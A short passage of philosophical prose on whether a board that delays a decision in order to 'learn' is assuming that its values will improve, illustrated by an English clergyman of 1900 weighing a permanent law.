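A critic who accepts all these sums could still correctly say that the board has taken a position on what the future should be. Members who choose to wait prefer a future that people choose after reflection to one that people choose now. They don't need an ideal for this, or even a view on whether the federation would be good, but they have still decided something in the middle sense.

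The word "learn" introduces the judgement. A forecaster can predict that people's values will change without claiming that the new values will be better. The sum depends on the assumption that the board will move closer to the truth, or at least to what its members would endorse after careful thought. Suppose the English clergyman of 1900 had put off a permanent law against births outside marriage in order to learn more. Most of his great-grandchildren would say that the country had learned something, but he might have regretted not passing the law while he could.
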